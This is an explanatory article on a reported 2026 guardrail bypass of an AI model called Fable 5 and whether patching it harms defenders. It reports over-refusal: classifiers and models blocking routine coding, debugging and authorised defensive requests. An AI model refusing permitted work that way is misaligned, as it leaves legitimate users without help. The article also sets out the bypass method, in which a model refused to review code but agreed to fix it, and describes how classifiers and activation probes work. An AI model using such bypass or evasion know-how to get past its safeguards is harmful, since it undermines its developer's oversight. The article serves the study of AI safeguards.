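# Can a guardrail bypass in a deployed AI model be patched without weakening the model for defensive security work?

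## What is a guardrail bypass, and what does it mean to patch one?

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that stops an AI model from giving help its developer has ruled out. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers, such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), rule out help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, among many other things. A bypass, which most people in the field call a jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model to get help that its guardrails should have blocked. Patching a bypass means changing the guardrails so that the bypass no longer works.

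Guardrails are difficult in cybersecurity because much of the work is dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders need the same skills and often ask the same questions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls in June 2026 in response to a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable public model, which led Anthropic to take the model offline for nearly three weeks. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to read the report of the bypass, argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that any attempt to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic patched it anyway. The disagreement depends on what kind of bypass it was and what kind of patch was available, and both "bypass" and "patch" have more than one meaning.

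### Some security vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner never intended, such as handing over a private file or running a stranger's commands. Publicly known vulnerabilities get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies them in a shared catalogue. For example, Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021, is CVE-2021-44228. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is a short program or input that shows the flaw can be triggered, often by only crashing the vulnerable program, and is a common starting point for an exploit.

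Defensive security work includes attacking systems. In a penetration test, an organisation pays people to break into its own systems and report how they did it. A red team does something similar but imitates a real adversary, often without warning the staff on duty. AI companies have borrowed the term "red team" for people who try, with permission, to get past a model's guardrails.

### The path of one request

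Suppose a programmer gives a model a file of code and asks it to find the security flaws. Several layers of guardrails can block a useful answer, but none is reliable alone.

The innermost guardrail is the model's own training. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and they include the kind of trick prompts people use in bypasses. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's collection of cyber bypass attempts, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those prompts are deliberately hostile, so neither figure describes ordinary use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also trained in a second, stricter boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky. The model then declines most of the dual-use work it would normally do.

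Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that judge whether an exchange with the model is harmful. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Fable models. They cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so the programmer's file could trigger a block even if the question did not. Classifiers can also check the answer while the model is still writing it.

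A third place to look is inside the model. On the way to choosing each word, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic system that reads these numbers with a probe, a very simple classifier. In its basic form the probe computes

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has computed the activations already, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate stage that makes the decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost of the whole arrangement at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues built and tested it against requests about chemical,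 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a field with far less everyday legitimate traffic than software security.

If a classifier blocks the request, the programmer may still get an answer. Blocked cyber requests to the Fable models go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user sees a notice about the switch, which is called a fallback. The conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back, and Anthropic warns people doing even routine security work to expect fallbacks often. Companies that build products on the model have to set up the fallback themselves; otherwise they receive a refusal with a label such as "cyber". Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, warns about that label: "Benign cybersecurity work can also trigger this category."

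Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A user can split an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts, a risk OpenAI includes in its threat model. Developers therefore review past activity. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them.

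The outermost layer controls who can use which model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, and at launch only approved members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals who pass identity checks can now apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

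### Four possible outcomes

Whatever the layers do between them, a request ends in one of four ways.

| | Guardrails let it through | Guardrails stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate request** | Right answer | Wrong block (false positive) |
| **Harmful request** | Miss (false negative) | Right block |

Developers cannot eliminate both kinds of error, so they choose which to tolerate. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless, to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this band the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra wrong blocks would frustrate users.

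The table also doesn't show that the right row for a dual-use request may depend on who sent it. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic puts exploit development and penetration testing in a class it calls high-risk dual use. These are daily tasks for security professionals, and whether a given case is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Anthropic chose to block the whole class on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

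### Universal, narrow and minor bypasses

Bypasses vary in how many kinds of requests they work on. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a bypass universal if the same added text gets a model to give prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow bypass works for only one or a few prompts. Cunningham and colleagues use a less demanding definition of "universal", which requires a bypass to work on a majority of target questions within a single field.

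Testing for bypasses requires an exact definition. Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find one strategy that would get eight forbidden questions answered. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer, and a strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. In one round the red-teamers found five such strategies, but none worked on all eight questions. A developer's report that nobody found a universal bypass therefore doesn't rule out that testers found some fairly broad ones.

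Anthropic also defines a milder grade, the minor bypass, which gets answers only to requests inside the safety margin or, sometimes, to ambiguous ones just beyond it. A minor bypass does not unlock the plainly dangerous help that the guardrails exist to prevent. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 bypass reported by the end of June 2026 in this grade.

### Disguised requests and ordinary ones

For the question of whether a patch must hurt defenders, breadth matters less than how the bypass works.

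In some bypasses, the user hides a plainly harmful request in an unusual form so that the guardrails miss it. Cunningham and colleagues give a harmless example in which a question about making hydrochloric acid, an ordinary laboratory chemical, is rewritten as a riddle that never names it. A patch can target the disguise itself. People with honest questions seldom write them as riddles, so a classifier that learns to catch the form should have little effect on them. Disguises also tend to make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two techniques of this general type.

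Other bypasses are ordinary, undisguised requests with dual-use output. For example, the maintainer of a free software library might ask a model to fix a security bug and then write a test confirming the fix. A good test passes on the new code and fails on the old code, which means it has to trigger the bug. The test therefore also serves as a proof of concept for attacking anyone who hasn't updated. An attacker could submit the same code with the same wording and get the same answer, so a patch that relies only on the text will block both the maintainer and the attacker, or neither.

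Moussouris put the Fable 5 case in this second group and denied that it was a bypass, since defenders ask for fixes and tests every day. Anthropic agreed that the technique involved only routine defensive work, but treated it as a bypass because it got an answer from inside the safety margin. They disagree mainly about whether getting a harmless answer past a deliberately broad guardrail counts as bypassing it.

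### Four things a patch can be

A developer that says it has patched a bypass may have retrained the model itself to decline requests it used to answer. Retraining changes the learned numbers that also produce the rest of the model's behavior.

It may instead have added a classifier or retrained an existing one, leaving the model unchanged. Anthropic patched Fable 5 this way.

A quicker change is to move a classifier's threshold, the score at which it starts blocking. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for one of their classifiers so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. With a lower threshold, the same classifier would have blocked more harmful requests and more harmless ones, without retraining.

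Finally, the developer may have restricted access, such as by reserving a capability for verified users or, in the extreme case, withdrawing the model. The bypass still works on the model, but fewer people can try it. Hayum treats identity checks and withdrawal as steps beyond patching, to be chosen according to the severity of the bypass. This list includes them because they are often the only options left when a classifier cannot distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones by their text.

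### Why a patch is unlike a software fix

The word "patch" comes from ordinary software, where it means a much more reliable fix. Suppose a program copies a user's input into a space with room for 100 characters, and a longer entry overwrites the memory next to it. A programmer finds the line responsible, adds a length check and tries the same entry again. The entry no longer causes an overflow, and the check will keep blocking it in the future.

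A model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and the same prompt can produce different answers because models usually choose their words partly at random. A classifier learns an approximate boundary between harmful and harmless from examples. More and better examples make this boundary more accurate, but as Hayum points out, no model generalises perfectly.

Developers measure a patch by making many bypass attempts and counting how many succeed. A high blocking rate can mislead because attackers can keep trying. If a guardrail stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for this by passing a model only if it withstands every attack in a series. Account bans also help because they cut off repeated attempts.

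Small counts are another weakness. Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older set of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against a newer design. The newer design's rate is about half the older one's, but with only two vulnerabilities, chance could explain the whole difference. A count of zero can also mislead. The round that produced no universal bypass included only attempts by members of a bounty programme. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal bypasses for the same system, using automated tools and much effort.

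Regression testing is the nearest equivalent to the programmer's retest. A developer runs old bypasses against a new model to check that they still fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists regression testing among the checks on Astra. The testing covers recorded bypasses and some variations on them.

The length check in the example also doesn't affect honest users, who had no reason to type past the limit. A guardrail, however, blocks some legitimate requests along with harmful ones. When Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5, it said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

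## What happened when the Fable 5 bypass was patched in 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The company considered the model they share better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable's guardrails were meant to keep those abilities from the general public. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the guardrails by moving staff from other teams. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the guardrails. No tester found a universal bypass. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, notes that the UK institute built a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that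 the model carries out step by step.

Security workers joked on launch day about how much the guardrails blocked. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without falling back to Opus.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's guardrails the week it launched and promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked for the tests or Amazon had run them on its own. Amazon's spokespeople said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

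The most detailed public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. According to her account for Luta Security, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus open-source code with flaws already in the CVE catalogue, as well as new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps.

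A model has to find a flaw before fixing it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could therefore use the same process to find weaknesses in a program.

Anthropic's description changed slightly in June. On June 12 it described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which fits the catalogued flaws better than the planted ones. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentioned no exploit, only test scripts that people had put together by hand. The two accounts may describe the same code, since a script that checks a security fix often has to trigger the flaw. But they differ on how much of the work the model did, which affects how much the bypass would help an unskilled attacker.

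People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the worry was Fable's ability to write proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). Anthropic later emphasized the same ability in its own account.

Officials described a much more serious bypass. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the administration said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Sources made a smaller claim to Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. Neither account matches what Moussouris and Anthropic say is in the report. Officials may have had other material, because CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's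 Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher whose separate claim of a bypass also alarmed them. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one such claim.

Anthropic picked Moussouris and gave her the report, so she was not a neutral choice. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unnamed source close to the administration's thinking said officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on what the researchers did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who followed the dispute closely, wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that he had seen nobody claim she was lying or mistaken about the report's contents.

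### The directive of June 12

The government learned of the bypass on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he did so that day and told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models worried him. The Financial Times, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported instead that Jassy raised only broad concerns about models' cyber abilities. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

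On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic patch the bypass or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it.

In the written directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and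 by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick apparently intended this. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the company couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

The bypass was probably not the only reason for such a drastic step. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were also unhappy about how many organisations had access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. The government's reaction is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the bypass was.

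### How serious was the bypass?

On the Friday calls, Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other public models. It published the evidence on June 30. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable had, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the single exploit demonstration, Anthropic named eight models:

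- five other Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- two from OpenAI: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

All eight could produce the same demonstration as Fable, and Anthropic said this was true of every model it tested. Haiku is the small, cheap Claude model, so the task cannot have been very demanding. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how much help it got, but that matters little here, because an attacker could have gotten what the Amazon researchers got from another model.

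The comparison didn't persuade the government, and there is a reasonable argument for the government's position. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If the concern is the capabilities that the guardrails restrict, a bypass is alarming even if the first people to use it get ordinary results. The Amazon researchers worked with flaws they already knew about, so neither their results nor a comparison using the same flaws can show what the technique would have produced on difficult, unfamiliar code.

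Mowshowitz, who thought nothing had gone wrong, proposed an experiment to settle the matter. It would use real, still vulnerable software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable and the reported technique, while others would try with the weaker models. If the Fable group did better, that would show the bypass gives attackers more capability than the weaker models do.

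Anthropic's June 30 post contains no experiment like this. It states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is well supported for the examples in the report but less so for the technique in general. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, gave another reason to think the technique's reach was limited. In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026), he said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

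On the public evidence, then, this was a real gap in the guardrails that had yielded nothing dangerous.

### Was Anthropic slow to act?

The day after the shutdown, David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to patch the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then imposed the controls "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to patch the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

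A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call included only a request to take Fable down, with no details. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The Anthropic source denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

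The accounts also differ on when the talks began. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. That seems to conflict with the Anthropic source's account of a first warning at 1 p.m., unless the source meant only the formal ultimatum.

Anthropic clearly resisted withdrawing Fable. It kept the model online until the directive arrived and said publicly that a narrow bypass should not be cause for a recall. Whether it also refused to patch the bypass is disputed, and a 90-minute deadline was far too short to train and test a new classifier. Anthropic could perhaps have made an existing classifier stricter for a few days and accepted that it would wrongly block more requests, but neither side has said whether they discussed this. Knowing when Anthropic learned of the bypass would help in judging its response. Herrera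 and Nolan write that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, but Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first got in touch.

Mowshowitz called the government's case nonsense, but he still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued, because the company needed the administration's goodwill regardless of the merits.

### The open letter

Over the weekend Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. It had just over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday, June 14, and roughly 100 by Monday, when *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported on it. Axios later counted nearly 150. Moussouris signed it, as did the chief executive of the security company Sophos and people from Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google.

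The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and building exploits, but not uniquely good, and that security teams already used other models for the same work. They said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Kimi could do what Amazon had got Fable to do. This is a claim about uplift, because the signatories said that attackers could already get the output, not that it was useless to them.

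The letter is good evidence of what working defenders need from a model, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. The signatories were also objecting to the loss of the whole model, and had no patch to judge because Anthropic had not yet announced a new classifier.

### From stand-off to return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, to meet White House officials. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday. They also cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such guardrails. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to bypasses was probably impossible, and many AI security specialists agree.

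The talks resumed and grew. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the Commerce Department's teams led the technical side, and the National Security Agency, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part. One source told Axios that the federal government had held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally need.

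Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter did not change the restrictions on Fable. For a few days, some organisations could use Mythos, which lacks the safety classifiers, while Fable, which has them, remained unavailable to outside users. This makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known users more than any filter.

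Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, meaning the risk that the technology would reach the wrong people. According to DW, he listed commitments that Anthropic had made in return, such as proactively detecting and addressing security problems, in a letter that Reuters saw. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which specific changes had persuaded officials. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

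Anthropic blocked one reported bypass technique almost completely, but this did not show that the guardrails were impossible to bypass. The company also agreed to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for the severity of bypasses.

### The patch and its cost

Anthropic closed the bypass with a new safety classifier that targets the behaviour Amazon's researchers had reported. It worked closely with the government while training the classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, as it does for other blocked cyber requests.

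According to Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8, the older fallback model, can find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable did. Someone who repeats the Amazon researchers' requests may therefore get much the same help from Opus, unless its own guardrails block them. On tasks this easy, the patch makes little difference to attackers or defenders. It matters more on hard code, where Fable is the better model and both groups lose its help.

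The patch led to more wrong blocks. In a post on X quoted by Fox Business, Anthropic described classifiers meant to "target and block more cybersecurity tasks" and said some routine tasks, such as coding and debugging, would fall back to Opus in the near term. It promised to refine the classifiers over the following weeks. The wrong blocks affected ordinary programmers as well as security specialists, which is unsurprising because the behaviour the classifiers were meant to block began with a request to fix code.

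Anthropic's announcement supports Moussouris's warning that a patch would weaken the model for defenders, at least for a time. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Johnson also expected the patch to make Fable even harder to use for defensive work.

### What the 99% figure measures

Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Johnson's article mistakenly gives the blocking rate as 99.9%, which would mean one miss per thousand attempts, while "over 99%" allows for nearly ten.

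The figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic did not publish results for variants, such as differently worded requests for the same help. The classifier may well catch many of these, since Anthropic described it as covering a behaviour and a wider set of security tasks. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts the figure was based on or how varied the code was. A test on thousands of unfamiliar programs would be much more convincing than one that reused the samples from Amazon's report.

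Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Because this praise includes the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already bypassed, it doesn't show how much the patch improved them. CAISI had little reason to flatter Anthropic, since the Commerce Department had imposed the controls, although by then both sides wanted a settlement.

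The wrong-block rate is the missing number that matters most to defenders. Anthropic said that wrong blocks would rise, but not by how much or from what level. The launch figure of at least 95% of sessions without a fallback can't replace that rate. It averages over all Fable users, including those who never did security work, and counts right and wrong blocks together. A classifier can reach a very high blocking rate on one technique by stopping most requests that resemble it. Without the wrong-block rate, nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much the new classifier did this.

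## Can a filter tell defensive requests from offensive ones?

Moussouris predicted that a patch would cost defenders something before Anthropic had announced its new classifier. Her reasons concern what it takes to repair a program, not anything particular to Anthropic's guardrails. In her post for Luta Security she wrote that the same holds for every capable model, including those that US export controls cannot reach. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

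1. The requests in the Amazon report were defensive.
2. To fix a flaw and test the fix, a model has to work out how someone could trigger the flaw.
3. Attackers want to know how to trigger it too.
4. A developer therefore can't keep that knowledge from attackers without making the model worse at fixing and testing.

Moussouris argues for the first and last steps and leaves the middle two mostly unstated, probably because they are obvious to people in her field. She told The Atlantic that Fable's behavior was just "the model working as intended". The programmer Simon Willison quoted this passage and, linking to the Luta Security post, added that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

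### A missing length check

For example, a parser, a program that reads image files and picks out their parts, might copy each file's caption into a space with room for 64 characters without checking the caption's length. A 500-character caption would spill into neighbouring memory and crash the parser. The fix is a single line that rejects any caption over 64 characters. A careful maintainer also writes a test that gives the parser a 500-character caption and confirms that it returns an error. To check that the test works, the maintainer runs it on the old version and confirms that the old version crashes.

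The test is now a proof of concept. Withholding it wouldn't help much, because the fix contains the number 64, and someone who compares the old code with the new can see what sort of caption the old version couldn't handle.

In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that a computer could make this inference on its own. (Their "patch" is an ordinary software fix.) They call the vulnerable program P, the fixed program P′, and a rule for judging whether a run of the program is safe φ. The goal is to find an input x for which

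φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

The maintainer's test meets both conditions because it crashes the old parser but not the new one. In this sense of the word, an exploit is the same thing as a good test of a security fix.

Brumley and colleagues reasoned that an input that fails a check added by a patch will probably cause trouble in the unpatched program. They tested this on five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for each without the source code, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. They concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has received a patch also has an exploit. They also noted that software makers could use the same technique to decide which bugs to fix first.

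The method works only for flaws that a programmer repairs by adding a check. If the maintainer had made more room for captions instead, there would have been no new check to work from. Some repairs don't require anyone to find the trigger. Translating the parser into a programming language that checks lengths automatically would remove this flaw and others like it, whether or not the maintainer knew about them. So the second step of the argument is true of nearly all tests but only most fixes.

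### From a crash to a working attack

*Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a reply on the blog of the security company Errata Security, called the paper overstated. The researchers did not use "exploit" to mean a working exploit. Producing a working exploit from a software fix takes many steps, and the researchers automated one of them, in certain cases.

The objection is fair, and it also bears on Moussouris's argument. Crashing someone's image viewer is a nuisance, but running commands on their computer requires controlling exactly what data overflows into memory and getting past the operating system's protections. The maintainer's test does neither. Because attackers want more knowledge than fixing and testing require, a filter could in principle allow the test and block the work of turning it into a working attack.

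In mid-2026 that work was still hard for models. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the research, describes a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent gets an input that triggers a flaw and must produce a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, had the best result, succeeding in 157 of 898 cases, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 120. Later models are more capable, and even these two could be quick when they succeeded. According to an industry comment in SecurityBrief US, Mythos Preview built working exploits from a publicly disclosed flaw in under a day, while serious flaws it found took about two weeks to fix on average. A crashing input becomes more useful to an attacker as this step gets easier on models without guardrails.

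Blocking exploit development would also hinder some defensive work. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tried Mythos on its own live code. The model combined minor bugs into more serious ones and wrote proofs of concept to test whether an attacker could use them. A security team with hundreds of reported flaws needs to know which ones are exploitable. Still, far more people fix bugs than develop exploits, so this block would affect fewer defenders than a block on bug fixing would.

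Moussouris is therefore right about fixing and testing, but her conclusion is too strong if "the capability" includes everything an attacker might want from Fable. Her conclusion also leaves out how much defenders would lose. A classifier withholds particular answers without changing the model's abilities, so the harm to defensive work depends on how many legitimate requests it blocks and how good the fallback is.

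### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access |
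| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, incident response | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic accepts that all security capabilities are dual use, but claims that some help attackers more and others help defenders more. Ransomware gives attackers far more than it gives defenders, while help with debugging mostly benefits people who maintain software. If that is right, a filter doesn't have to identify who is asking. It can allow the kinds of task that help defenders more as a group, even though some attackers will benefit too. Security specialists have long defended the responsible publication of vulnerabilities on the same grounds.

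This partly answers Moussouris, but it also concedes a good deal to her. Anthropic classifies fixing known flaws as benign, so by its own standard it should not want to block such requests. It blocks them only because its classifiers can't reliably tell them from more harmful ones.

The asymmetry is Anthropic's judgement, and it offers no measurements to support it. There is some evidence for it in finding flaws: Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla then fixed. But Mozilla was examining its own browser in cooperation with Anthropic, so we can't infer from its success what the balance would be if anyone could use the model on anyone's code. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits. Penetration testers, for example, evade antivirus software to test whether it works. Anthropic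 blocks such tasks anyway because attackers use them so often and the potential harm is so great.

Even a very good filter would have trouble applying one of these boundaries. Whether a request to find and fix flaws is benign or high-risk depends partly on how hard the flaw is to find, and on whether other widely available models could find it. Users often don't know this when they send the code. A classifier can't determine it from the request alone either, though one that also reads the answer might make a reasonable estimate. Since Anthropic defines the boundary by what other models can do, it moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

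### What the text can settle

Reflection AI, which makes its own large language models, arrived at a similar classification when it built a monitor for cyber misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) classifies developing software fixes as always harmless, and deploying worms and stealing credentials as always harmful. It classifies penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only when someone does them for an offensive or malicious purpose.

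For tasks at either extreme, the content of the request is enough. It can also separate many requests that look alike at first. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give a series of requests that all start with scanning a private collection of Python code:

- Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack.
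- Looking for common security flaws contributes a little.
- Writing exploits for those flaws is the main technical work of an attack.
- Finding vulnerable systems on the internet and running the exploits against them is nearly the whole attack.

These requests can be told apart without knowing who the user is. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, rate requests on five properties: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer involves, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A developer can then use the ratings to set rules, such as allowing only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

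The ratings can distinguish requests that a list of forbidden topics would treat alike. Asking how to make a script start automatically on a Windows computer is a common administrative question. Asking the same about a Cisco Meraki network device is rarer and needs more expertise. It is also riskier, because these devices are less able to detect intruders. Established catalogues of attack techniques put both requests under the same heading.

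The raters ignored users' stated purposes, since anyone can lie about them. But Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for the same actions, purely because the introductory words differed.

Honest statements of purpose can make a model more likely to refuse. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students mentioned that they were authorised or on the defending side, and 11.6% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but when the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the mention and kept the tasks the same, the first group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%.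 Current models may behave quite differently, but anyone can type a claim of authorisation, so it can't be strong evidence that a request is defensive.

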